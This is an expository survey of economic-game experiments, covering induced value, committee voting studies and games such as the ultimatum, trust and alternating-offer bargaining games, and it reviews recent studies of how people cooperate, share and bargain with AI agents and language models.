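# Economic-game experiments as a test of how people respond to AI agents, and whether their findings hold in the field

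## How an economic-game experiment is run and what it controls

In an economic-game experiment, people make choices under exact rules and earn money that depends on what they and the other players choose. Economists began running these experiments in the 1950s to study markets and games, and political scientists adopted them in the early 1970s to study committees and elections. Researchers now use the same games to study how people treat AI agents, which are programs that make their own moves in a game, negotiation or vote. An agent may follow a fixed rule or run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

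Before millions of people meet AI agents that bargain over prices or vote in committees, it is useful to know how people will respond to them. Releasing an agent and watching what people do may not show why they do it. A customer who rejects the agent's offer may resent dealing with a machine, may have a better price elsewhere, or may never have wanted the product much. In a laboratory, the experimenter can rule out the last two explanations by deciding beforehand what the product is worth to the customer and what the customer gets without a deal.

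### Environment, institution and behaviour

Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for work on these methods, gave the standard description of an economic experiment in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). He divided the experiment into three parts. The environment is the people, what each of them wants and knows, and the resources they hold. The institution is the rules that determine who may do what, when, and how choices turn into outcomes. Behaviour is what people then do. The experimenter builds the environment and the institution, and only observes the behaviour.

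To set up an institution such as majority rule in the laboratory, an experimenter has to specify the committee's procedures in detail before it can start. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, lists some of the choices: how members make proposals, whether a chair decides who speaks, and how members amend a motion. Robert's Rules of Order, the American handbook of parliamentary procedure, covers such matters in more than 800 pages.

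Charles Plott, who brought Smith's methods into political science, put the same idea as what he called the fundamental equation, which Hersch and Houser, in *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott*, quote:

preferences ∘ institutions ∘ physical possibilities = outcomes

The circles mean "combined with". If an experimenter changes one term on the left and holds the other two fixed, any systematic change in the outcome comes from the term that changed. Historical data rarely allow this comparison. Two countries with different voting rules also have different voters, and the voters may have picked the rules. *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey, 2005) makes this the main argument for laboratory experiments. Because the experimenter sets preferences and institutions from outside, the results support claims about cause, while historical data usually support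 only claims about correlation.

### Induced value

Preferences are the hardest thing to control because nobody can see them. Smith's method, called induced value, gives subjects known preferences by paying them according to a schedule. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, explains it with a buyer in an experimental market who purchases units of an abstract commodity from other subjects. The experimenter then buys those units back at prices listed in a schedule set in advance. Suppose the schedule is as follows.

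| Unit | Experimenter pays | Buyer's profit at a market price of $1.75 | Buyer's profit at a market price of $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.00 | $1.25 | $2.00 |
| Second | $2.00 | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Third | $1.25 | −$0.50 | $0.25 |

At a price of $1.75, a buyer who wants to make the most money buys two units and earns $1.50. At $1.00, the same buyer buys all three and earns $3.25. The experimenter therefore knows this buyer's demand at every price, and can add up all the buyers' schedules to get the demand of the whole market.

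The trick works for people who differ widely in how much they care about money. The experimenter pays the buyer a total of R(q) for q units, which the buyer purchases at the market price p. The buyer's utility of money, U, is unknown. The buyer wants to maximize U[R(q) − pq], and at the maximum, (R′(q) − p) × U′ = 0. As long as more money is always better, U′ is positive, so R′(q) = p. The buyer therefore keeps buying until the next unit brings in just what it costs, and this stopping point doesn't depend on U.

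This method depends on five conditions that Smith arrived at, which Healy goes through in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides from 2026. One, mentioned above, is that people must prefer more of the reward to less (nonsatiation). The reward must also depend on what the subject does, in a way the subject understands (saliency). A fee for turning up does not meet this condition, because everybody gets it whatever they choose. The reward must also outweigh anything else the subject cares about, such as avoiding the tedium of following an auction (dominance). At a price of exactly $2.00, the buyer in the table gains nothing from the second unit and may not bother to buy it. In two of his own market experiments, Smith paid buyers and sellers a commission of 5 cents on top of their trading profit, and a small payment of that kind is enough to make such a trade worthwhile.

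Privacy requires that subjects know only their own payoffs. If they could see everyone's, some would act out of envy or sympathy, or just try to come first. Parallelism, the last of the five, is an assumption about the world rather than a design rule. It means that laboratory findings also hold outside the laboratory under similar conditions, and economists have argued over it since it was proposed.

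Dominance and privacy are poorly suited to the study of AI agents. Smith was mostly interested in markets, where a subject's feelings about the other traders interfere with the test. But a researcher studying how people treat a machine wants to observe those feelings, or their absence. Healy raises the same doubt by asking students to discuss whether an experimenter should want to rule out concern for others at all.

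### Committees on a blackboard

Plott saw that a payment schedule could give people political preferences as easily as economic ones. He and the political scientist Morris Fiorina recruited subjects for 65 five-person committees and reported their decisions in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978). Each committee had to agree on one point on a blackboard grid, which represented the policy space. In the theory, the two axes could stand for defence spending and a tax rate, but the experimenters left them unlabelled. Each member was paid the most if the committee chose that member's ideal point, and less the farther the choice was from it.

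A session began at a point that paid everyone badly. Any member could raise a hand and propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it. This went on until a majority voted to adjourn. The experimenters then paid each member according to the last point passed.

The main prediction was the core, the set of points that no other point can defeat in a majority vote. For example, a core can exist when one member's ideal is at (50, 50) and the other four are at (30, 50), (80, 50), (50, 20) and (50, 90). The point (50, 50) lies on the line between the left and right members and on the line between the top and bottom members. Any other point is further from the middle member's ideal and from the ideal of at least one member of each pair, so at least three of the five members prefer (50, 50) to it.

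If the middle member's ideal moves slightly, to (60, 45), and the others stay the same, the old winner loses to (52, 49), which is closer to the ideals of the shifted member, the right-hand member and the bottom member. The shifted member's own ideal loses to (60, 49), which the left, right and top members all prefer. Every point now loses to some other point, so the core is empty. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that when this happens, a suitable series of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other. Many readers took this to mean that anything could happen in a committee without a core.

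Fiorina and Plott tested committees with and without a core. When there was a core, committees ended up near it, but few landed exactly on it. According to Palfrey's survey, 7 of 40 did in the largest series. In another series 3 of 10 did, and the average outcome was (60, 72) when the core was (61, 69). Still, of the 16 hypotheses they compared, the core predicted the outcomes best. For the series without a core, they moved one member's ideal point a short distance, much as in the example. The outcomes still gathered in the middle of the space with little scatter, about as they had before.

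Palfrey considers this the most important of the findings. In the mathematics, a core either exists or does not, and a tiny change in one person's preferences can abolish it, but the committees' behaviour changed only a little when preferences changed a little. The experimenters had not expected the models to do even this well. In a passage that Hersch and Houser reproduce, the experimenters admit they had suspected that formal models of committees had little merit beyond logical rigour.

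Small design choices could change the results considerably. Fiorina and Plott compared their adjournment rule with one that other researchers had used, which ends a session once a proposal has beaten five alternatives. If members had behaved the same way under that rule, 17 of the 40 outcomes in the largest series would have been different. The size of the payments also mattered. Fiorina and Plott thought the difference between high and low stakes was large enough to cast doubt on many psychological experiments with unpaid or barely paid subjects. In Palfrey's milder reading, low payments scattered the outcomes more widely, but committees reached the exact core about as often as they did with high payments.

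Later experimenters deliberately changed the institution. Kormendi and Plott kept one of the original sets of preferences but let a single member block any proposal. In theory, this extends the core from a single point to a line between that point and the blocking member's ideal point. Palfrey reports that outcomes shifted with the core, and shifted again when a different member held the blocking power. Rules can also reverse the effect of other rules. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) describes experiments by Agranov and Tergiman in which committees could exchange messages before dividing a sum of money. Under majority rule, the messages helped the proposer because members privately undercut one another for a place in the winning coalition. When every member had to agree, the messages were mostly public and about fairness, and the shares were more equal.

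Researchers have since used the method to study voter turnout and juries, work that Palfrey (2009) reviews in an article also titled *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy*. They still use it to compare constitutions. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) found that groups tend towards less demanding voting rules when reaching a decision is costly and when being outvoted costs little.

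### When the committee meets again

The committees in Fiorina and Plott's experiment each made only one decision, but most real committees meet repeatedly. Fiorina and Plott wrote that a model that works for isolated committees may fail if members treat a decision as one move in a longer game.

Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, took two of the original sets of preferences, one with a core and one without, and had committees decide repeatedly while each member's preferences stayed fixed. As in the 1978 experiments, whether a core existed made no noticeable difference. The pull of the core held up less well. Decisions moved away from it as the experiment went on, although theory predicts that committees will settle on it with practice.

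A preference for fair shares may be part of the reason. Eavey and Miller had earlier designed a committee problem in which the core and the fair outcome were different options, and Palfrey reports that committees chose the fair one 8 times out of 10. This suggests that fairness matters, but Salant and Goodstein offered another explanation. They assumed that people ignore small differences in pay, and used their own experiment to estimate how small those differences must be. Applied to Eavey and Miller's problem, their model has exactly two stable outcomes, the core and the fair one, even if nobody cares about fairness.

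Whatever the cause, a prediction that did well for single meetings did worse for repeated ones. This matters for forecasting how people will treat AI agents, because a customer or colleague will often deal with the same agent many times, while a typical experiment lasts an hour or two.

### The working rules

Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, observes that any test of a theory also assumes that the payoffs were adequate, the subjects relevant, and the instructions clear. When a prediction fails, either the theory or one of these assumptions may be wrong. Most of the laboratory's working rules are meant to make the assumptions more likely to hold.

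The first requirement is real payment, because people may not treat their own money the way they say they would treat imaginary money. Smith accepted that experiments with imaginary profits can be informative, but their results are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the group of subjects and the difficulty of the task.

Random assignment means that chance decides who plays which role and who faces which version of the game. In an experiment on AI agents, a computer might randomly pair half the subjects with a human partner and half with a program. Any differences between the two groups in age, temperament or experience with computers are then due to chance, and with enough subjects they average out.

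Anonymity keeps subjects' lives outside the laboratory from affecting how they play. Subjects usually sit in separate cubicles and play over a network, so they need not fear a quarrel afterwards. The members in Fiorina and Plott's experiment sat in one room and could see each other, so the experimenters kept the payoffs secret instead. Secrecy made side deals harder to strike and spared members embarrassment over who stood to earn what. Because payoffs were secret, members often assumed that everyone had the same payoff schedule. Those with ideal points at the edge of the space would plead for a fairer outcome, and when the central members gave way, those at the edge earned considerably more money than the central members did.

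Comprehension tests help experimenters avoid mistaking confusion for generosity. Before play starts, subjects answer questions about the rules, such as what each player would earn after a given pair of choices, and the game begins only once they have answered correctly.

Experimenters in the economic tradition also do not deceive their subjects, as much for practical reasons as for ethical ones. A subject who suspects that the payment schedule is false, or that the "other player" does not exist, responds to that suspicion, and the experimenter loses control of the incentives the schedule was meant to set. Subjects also talk to one another, so deception in one laboratory can make subjects suspicious in another and distort the data there.

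Finally, experimenters prefer neutral wording. Subjects trade units of an unnamed good, because a name such as "broccoli" would bring in tastes that the schedule does not cover. An experimenter who tells subjects that their partner is an AI deliberately gives up some of that neutrality.

### Four standard games

Four games recur in research on AI agents. Each takes only a few minutes to explain and has an obvious move for a player who cares only about money.

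In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive offer, and the proposer, knowing this, would offer almost nothing. People rarely play that way. Palfrey reports that the most common offer is an equal split and the average is about 60–40.

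In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. They might earn $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns $5 and the other earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

In the trust game, the first player receives some money, say $10, and may send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures the first player's trust, and the amount returned measures the second player's trustworthiness.

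In a **public goods game**, each member of a group decides how much of a private sum to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the members. With four members and a multiplier of 1.6, every dollar contributed returns 40 cents to the contributor and $1.60 to the group. The group therefore earns the most when everyone contributes the full sum, but each member can earn more by keeping their money while the others contribute.

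Money serves a slightly different purpose here than in Smith's markets. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deny the other player $8. The payment schedule cannot explain that choice, but it shows what the choice cost the responder. If responders turned down $2 from a person and accepted it from an AI agent, the experimenter would have measured, in dollars, a difference in how people treat the two.

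### From the laboratory to the field

Research settings range from the laboratory to the field, where people act for their own reasons and no experimenter has arranged the situation. Several kinds of experiment fall between the two, and an AI agent that haggles over prices could appear in any of them.

In a laboratory experiment, subjects come to a room, often on a university campus, and bargain with an AI agent over an abstract good whose value the experimenter has set. The experimenter controls what the subjects see, whom they can talk to and how long they have.

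An online experiment keeps the payment schedule and the rules but lets people play from home through a web page. Researchers can recruit thousands of subjects from a wider population than students, but they no longer know whether a subject is paying attention or getting answers from a chatbot.

A framed field experiment uses participants with experience in the market being studied. For example, used-car dealers might bargain with the AI agent over actual cars, knowing that researchers are recording them. Because the dealers' experience and the cars are real, the result is easier to apply to the car trade, but the experimenter no longer decides what a car is worth to a dealer.

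A natural field experiment is a randomised experiment run in an ordinary setting, where the subjects do not know they are being studied and so do not change their behaviour for a researcher. For example, a company might randomly route half of its incoming calls to an AI agent and half to human staff, then compare how many callers in each group buy.

Researchers can randomly assign the partner in all four settings, so all four can show that the agent caused a difference. Other kinds of control weaken as the setting gets closer to the field. Palfrey, who left field experiments out of his survey, notes that they offer less control than laboratory experiments and are harder to replicate. The main loss is induced value. The company learns how many more callers turn down the agent than turn down a human salesperson, which a laboratory experiment cannot show, but not what any caller gave up by saying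 no.

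## What has to be held fixed when one player is an AI

When a company routes half of its calls to an AI agent, those callers know or suspect that they are talking to a machine, and the machine may also sell differently from a person, for example by answering faster or dropping the price sooner. If they buy less often than the other callers, the company cannot tell whether they disliked dealing with a machine or disliked the way this one sells. A laboratory experiment has the same problem unless the experimenter varies what players believe about their partner separately from how the partner behaves.

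The identity effect is the change in a person's behaviour caused by knowing that the partner is an AI, with the partner's behaviour held fixed. The table below uses invented numbers to show how to isolate it. Each cell gives the share of subjects who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Partner plays like a human | Partner plays like an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Partner labelled human | 50% | 60% |
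| Partner labelled AI | 40% | 50% |

The partner plays the same way within each column, so the 10-point drop from the top row to the bottom row is the identity effect. Researchers use the term "machine penalty" for the reduction in cooperation or giving that occurs because people know their partner is a machine. The 10-point rise from left to right is the effect of how the AI plays, since the label stays the same within each row.

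The simplest experiment fills only the top left and bottom right cells, with humans labelled as humans and an AI labelled as an AI. These subjects penalise the machine, but its way of playing offsets the penalty, so both cells show 50% and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that people treat the two alike. With real data, the identity effect may also differ between the columns. People might forgive a selfish move from a human but not from a machine.

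Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, compared the same two cells. Subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either the language model GPT-5.2 or another subject, and chatted with their partner before every round. Those paired with the AI cooperated about 8 percentage points more. But the AI opened almost every game by cooperating and rarely defected first, which would probably win cooperation for any partner. Subjects also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and only 40 with a human, and the two groups played in laboratories in different cities.

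First-round choices help a little to separate the effect of the label from that of the AI's conduct, because neither player has yet seen the other move in that game. The gap was already there in the first round. But by then subjects had read the AI's messages, and in every game after the first they had also played against it before. The 8-point gap therefore combines both effects.

To isolate the effect of the label, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, used only human players. They had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three, with some labelled on screen as AI. Nobody saw their own label, so the players shown as AI had no reason to start out playing differently. In groups with both labels, the players shown as AI earned about 18% less per round than those shown as human. Over ten rounds, a player who keeps getting poor offers may become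 more stubborn or more timid, so the design is certain to hold the partner's behaviour fixed only at the start.

### Who gets the machine's money

A human partner keeps the money a subject gives them, but money given to a program may never leave the research budget. A subject who shares only with the human may therefore be no less generous towards people when playing the program.

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, checked the instructions of 160 earlier experiments for what subjects learned about the machine's earnings. In 132 experiments, subjects learned nothing about them. In 14 they learned that the machine earned the money, and in five that nobody did. Only nine experiments had a human beneficiary, meaning a person who receives the money an AI agent earns. The beneficiary was the programmer in two of these and an uninvolved person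 in the other seven.

The researchers then compared these arrangements in an online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions. Some played a dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. Each subject chose 30 times between two splits, one better for the subject and one more generous to the partner, and was paid for one choice picked at random. Others played a version in which the partner moved first, either taking a fixed split or leaving the choice to the subject. The researchers randomly assigned each subject one of six descriptions of the partner.

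| Partner | Who receives the partner's earnings | How often subjects shared |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Subjects are not told | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

The machine's behavior cannot explain these differences. In the dictator game, the partner does nothing. In the other game, the researchers trained the machine to imitate human first movers, and subjects chose before learning what the partner had done.

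Subjects shared about 6 points less when a machine was placed between them and the person who got the money, and a further 10 to 15 points less when no person got the money. Most of the drop in sharing with machines in this experiment was therefore a response to the lack of a human recipient.

Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much subjects would pay to help the partner. In their model, a subject who is ahead of the partner and has no kind or unkind move to answer gets utility

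u = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff.

An extra pound for the partner raises the subject's utility by β, and giving up x pounds lowers it by (1 − β)x, so the subject breaks even at x = β/(1 − β). For a human partner, β was about 0.35, which means the average subject would give up a little over 50 pence to raise the partner's earnings by a pound. For a machine with a human beneficiary, β was about 0.25 and the subject would give up a little over 30 pence. For a machine without one, β was close to zero. Subjects who were behind gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings, whoever the partner was.

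The result for subjects who weren't told where the money went matters most for interpreting the older literature, because most earlier experiments didn't tell subjects either. These subjects shared about as rarely as those who had read that the machine kept the money. When the researchers later asked them where the money went, 41.9% answered that nobody received it, compared with only 18.2% of 150 new people who read the same instructions but did not play. The new group was also much more likely to suspect that the experimenter kept it (21.4% against 3.8%).

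The researchers conclude that players believed whatever made it easier to be selfish. But players stated their beliefs after they had chosen, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. Either way, if the experimenter doesn't say where the money goes, subjects have to guess part of the payment schedule. Later experiments also varied the human beneficiary in bargaining games, with mixed results.

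### What subjects believe about the machine

A subject may defect against an AI because they are indifferent to it or because they expect it to defect. The dictator game rules out the second reason, since the partner makes no move to predict. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) instead chose a game in which generosity has little role and predicting the other players is most of the task.

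The game is called the beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers had to guess which faces other readers would find prettiest. Here, three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. Whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, and players who tie split the prize.

The average cannot be higher than 100, so the target cannot be higher than 66.7, and it makes no sense to choose a number above 66. If all three players realise this, the target cannot be higher than 44. If they all realise that too, nobody goes above 44, and the next limit is 29. The limits after that are 19, 12, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and, at the eleventh step, 0. When everyone chooses zero, nobody can do better by switching to another number, so zero is the game's Nash equilibrium.

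Zero is a good choice only if the other players reason nearly as far. If one player chooses zero and the others choose 20 and 30, the average is 16.7 and the target, two-thirds of that, is 11.1, so the player who chose 20 is closest and wins. A low number therefore suggests that a player expects the opponents to reason a lot.

Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play against two other students and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers had asked both chatbots the question two months earlier and used the stored answers. The students saw no results until the end of the session, so they could respond only to what they expected the chatbots to do.

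The average number fell from 29 against humans to 23 against the chatbots. Half of the subjects chose a lower number against the chatbots, by an average of 18 points, and 38% chose a higher one, by an average of 7. The share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%, which accounts for much of the drop in the average.

The researchers also tested whether the better strategists accounted for the shift. They identified these subjects with a two-player version of the game, in which choosing zero can never lose because the lower number is always closer to the target. If the numbers are 0 and 10, for example, the average is 5 and the target is 3.3. Twelve subjects chose zero in at least one such game, showed they could win against numbers they already knew, and made choices that fitted their own predictions. These twelve were a sixth of the sample but made a third of the zero choices against the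 chatbots, or just over half by another of the paper's counts. The numbers are small, and the difference from the other subjects falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Of the eleven subjects who chose zero against the chatbots, six said that a chatbot could reason its way to zero. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing zero so that all three players could share the prize. This expectation is odd, because the players would share the same £3 if they all chose 25.

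Both chatbots had chosen 50. Any lower number, including zero, beats two choices of 50, so subjects who overrated the chatbots lost nothing. In a trust game, the same mistake could cost them money.

Subjects always faced humans first, which weakens the result because some may have understood the game better by the time they faced the chatbots. In three of the four sessions, the comparable game against humans came fairly late, after subjects had some practice. In those sessions, the difference in averages shrinks to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in zero choices, from 5.6% to 16.7%, holds up better but is only marginally significant. If half of the subjects had faced the chatbots first, the researchers could have separated learning from beliefs about AI.

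The evidence on subjects' reasons is also indirect, since it comes from an unpaid question they answered after choosing. Paying subjects to predict the AI's move before they choose would show more clearly what they expect. The label also needs careful wording, because "AI" can suggest anything from a simple script to a chatbot. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), researchers told 30 participants in turn that their opponent was a human, a rule-based AI and a language model.

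### Whether subjects know that the partner is a machine

In 2018 Google presented Duplex, a voice assistant that booked restaurant tables by telephone and said "um" and "ah" like a person. Critics called it deceitful and demanded that such systems identify themselves as machines. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, measured how much worse a machine did in a prisoner's dilemma of at least 50 rounds when it identified itself.

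The experiment used 698 people recruited online and covered all four combinations of actual partner and stated partner. About half played with another person, and the rest played with S++, a program that learns during the game. In each group, the experimenters told some subjects the truth about their partner and lied to the others.

| | Partner was human | Partner was S++ |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects told "human" | 170 | 160 |
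| Subjects told "bot" | 180 | 188 |

The bot S++ rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection. Subjects cooperated with it 46% of the time, compared with 41% with humans. Telling subjects that their partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, whether or not it was true. Subjects cooperated more with S++ than with an actual human when they thought it was human, but less for most of the game when they knew it was a bot. That gap closed only because cooperation between humans declined.

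The researchers told another 190 subjects that their partner was a bot, but that people do better if they treat it like a human. These subjects cooperated no more than those who had not received the advice.

The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after allowing for how often the partner had cooperated so far. This suggests that the penalty was not a simple refusal to deal with a machine.

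The comparison is less clean in later rounds because S++ adapted to how subjects treated it. Its target payoff started at the level of mutual cooperation and fell when subjects defected, which made it less likely to seek cooperation again. The target fell further when subjects knew they were playing a bot. The same program therefore behaved differently under the two labels, and part of the gap in later rounds may be subjects' reaction to this behaviour.

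A partner whose play doesn't depend on what subjects do avoids the problem. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) placed one program among three people in a public goods game and labelled it human or AI. The program always contributed everything in some groups, always contributed nothing in others, and matched the previous round's average in a third set. Across the three sets, the researchers detected no effect of the label, although subjects saw only the group's total and could not tell what the program had contributed.

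The sessions with S++ took place almost five years before ChatGPT's release, so the 10 points are weak evidence of how people would treat a chatbot now. Any company whose AI agent makes sales calls still faces the trade-off.

The four-cell design conflicts with the economists' rule against deception, because a researcher has to lie to present a human as a bot or a bot as a human. Godazgar and colleagues accepted the deception, but they told subjects the truth about the payments and revealed at the end that every player had been human.

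Even so, 9.2% of their subjects said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were really AI. In the public goods experiment, 18.6% had doubted the description of their group. Doubters probably react less to a label, which would make the identity effect look smaller than it is. Such doubts can also carry over to other researchers' experiments, because many people on recruitment websites take part in many studies.

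Researchers can get some of the same information without a false label. Von Schenk and colleagues built a program that imitated human play, roughly matching how people behave, so they could pair participants with a humanlike partner that was truthfully labelled as AI.

Another option is not to tell participants whether their partner is an AI. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), participants played a communication game with either a person or GPT-5, both called a "partner". This design isolates the effect of how the AI plays, but not the effect of knowing that the partner is an AI. It was also somewhat misleading, because participants with an AI partner waited through a random delay that imitated the search for a human one.

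Experimenters can also tell subjects truthfully that their partner may be a person or an AI. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on experiments in which people responded worse when they knew an AI was making the decisions but behaved normally when they were unsure. Behavior in the uncertain condition may therefore not fall halfway between behavior toward a partner labeled as a person and one labeled as an AI.

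### Fixed program, hidden person or live language model

With a fixed program, every subject plays against the same rule, and another laboratory can copy it exactly. But a program that always contributes everything is a poor stand-in for an agent that argues, makes promises and changes its decisions.

A language model can do all of that, but it may answer the same message differently each time. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) describe the problems this causes in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, drawing on four of their own studies of in-car assistants and image generators. Laboratory methods assume that the system behaves consistently. When it does not, researchers may attribute chance variation in the model's output to the product's design. In a bargaining game, one subject might get a friendly message and the next a curt one, and the experimenter might mistake the difference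 in their replies for a difference between the subjects.

One remedy is to generate the AI's output in advance, as Barak and Costa-Gomes did. Every subject then faces the same AI, but this works only in games where the AI's move does not depend on the subject's. Another is to have a hidden person play the part of the AI, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. Park and colleagues note that the person may respond slowly and lack the expertise the AI is supposed to have. In an economic game, the hidden person also plays like a human, so the experimenter learns how subjects react to the AI label but not how they react to the way an AI plays.

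If the model runs live, the experimenter has to record enough detail for someone else to recreate the AI player. The product name is not enough, because the company may change the model behind it. Anwar and Georgalos used a dated version of GPT-5.2 and reported its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Many models also have a temperature setting, which controls how random their choice of words is, and the experimenter should record that too.

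The prompt can matter as much as the model. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes experiments by Wang and colleagues in which people and language models often cooperated when the prompt asked the model to care about fairness, but cooperated less when it asked the model to be selfish or cooperative. Two experimenters using the same version of a model could therefore report opposite results about how people treat AI if their prompts differed.

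Experimenters also have to decide whether the model will remember earlier games. Anwar and Georgalos reset the model before each new game, so it started without any memory of the earlier ones, and did not tell it how many games there would be. The human subjects did remember the earlier games. An experimenter who let the model remember them too would be studying a longer relationship.

Park and colleagues also advise logging what goes wrong, including delays and false statements by the model. A slow reply can reveal that the partner is a machine when the experimenter meant not to disclose it, and a false statement about the payoffs changes the game the subject thinks they are playing. Even with a complete record, the 180 subjects who played against GPT-5.2 show how people respond to only one model with one prompt.

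## Bargaining with an AI

An ultimatum game ends with a single answer, but people haggling over a price usually make several offers, and both sides lose something from delay. Economists study this with the alternating-offer game, in which two players take turns proposing a split and the money loses value each time one of them rejects an offer. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people play a three-stage version against a language model. Companies already use AI negotiators. Walmart's chatbots, for example, negotiate prices and terms with suppliers.

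### Working the game backwards

The players have 100 points to divide. The first mover makes an offer at stage 1. The second mover can refuse it and make an offer at stage 2, and the first mover can refuse that and make a final offer at stage 3. If the second mover refuses that too, both get nothing. Each stage of delay multiplies the first mover's points by 0.6 and the second mover's by 0.4, so waiting hurts the second mover more.

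| Stage | Who makes the offer | Value of a point to the first mover | Value of a point to the second mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First mover | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Second mover | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | First mover | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If both players care only about their own earnings, and both know this, they can find the best opening offer by working backward from the end of the game.

At stage 3, the second mover gets nothing by refusing and so accepts anything, which lets the first mover keep all 100 points, worth 36 by then. At stage 2, the second mover therefore has to offer the first mover 60 points, which are worth 60 × 0.6 = 36. The second mover keeps the other 40, which are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. At stage 1, the first mover therefore has to offer only 16 points and keeps 84.

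If δ₁ and δ₂ are the first and second movers' discount factors, the opening offer is 100 × δ₂ × (1 − δ₁). The offer is higher when the second mover loses less by waiting, and lower when the first mover loses less by waiting.

Human bargainers don't play this way. Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth ran this game and several variants in 1989, and Fu and colleagues copied one of their designs. First movers got the larger share, but the splits did not closely match the theory. Some second movers refused an offer and then proposed a split that would earn them less. For example, a second mover who refuses 30 points and then proposes an equal split can get only 50 × 0.4 = 20 points. These players seem willing to give up points to avoid an unfair deal.

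A selfish first mover who expects such refusals will also offer much more than 16, so a high offer alone does not show whether the mover is generous or cautious. Later experiments also found that people lean towards equal splits. In a 2024 experiment summarised by Fu and colleagues, Heggedal and McKay found that changing the discount factors had only small and mixed effects, although in theory those factors determine the whole split.

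### The Osaka experiment

Fu and colleagues recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka in March 2026 and assigned 26 to each of three treatments. Most were students, and 86% regularly used ChatGPT. Participants had to answer eight questions about the rules correctly before they could start. Each person played ten rounds, and the first mover was chosen at random in each round. Players exchanged only numbers. One randomly drawn round counted for payment, and each point in it paid 40 yen.

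In one treatment, subjects played against each other. In another, they played against GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, and the instructions said that the AI's points would not count towards anybody's payment. In the third, they also played against the AI, but each subject had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI in the same role had earned from somebody else, instead of their own earnings. The points a subject gave to the AI could therefore become another subject's money.

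| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI with human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by human first movers | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among their 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that human second movers accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games settled at stage 1 | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Games without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

First movers offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered a human, and their average offer did not rise significantly when the AI had a beneficiary, another person who might get its money. Second movers accepted unfair offers, meaning those below 50, about equally often from humans and from the AI, but almost always accepted them when the AI had a beneficiary. They refused 18 of 129 unfair offers from the AI without a beneficiary and only 3 of 126 with one. Agreements also came earlier with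 a beneficiary.

In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, naming a human beneficiary made people share more with a machine. In the Osaka experiment, naming one changed how people responded to offers, but the offers they made stayed about the same.

### Why only the responders reacted

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the first mover's advantage. First movers have good reason to press their strong position, so concern for an unseen beneficiary may be too weak to change their offers. Second movers have no such advantage to protect, and their choice directly affects whether the other person gets any money. In support, Fu and colleagues report that human first movers earned more on average against the AI (56.3 points) than against other humans (51.4).

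That evidence is partly circular. Most games ended at stage 1, where the first mover earns 100 minus the offer, so a lower offer raises the measured advantage by definition. The discount factors, which create the advantage in theory, were the same in all three treatments.

A simpler explanation is that the two players had to give up different amounts to help the beneficiary. A first mover who wants to give the beneficiary ten more points has to give up ten. A second mover who accepts 40 points loses nothing, since refusing could not have brought in more, and the beneficiary may get the other 60. This fits the estimates by von Schenk and colleagues, in which people would give up only a little over 30 pence for a machine's beneficiary to get a pound. People with those preferences would not give up ten points for the beneficiary to get ten, but would willingly let the beneficiary have 60 when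 they lose nothing themselves.

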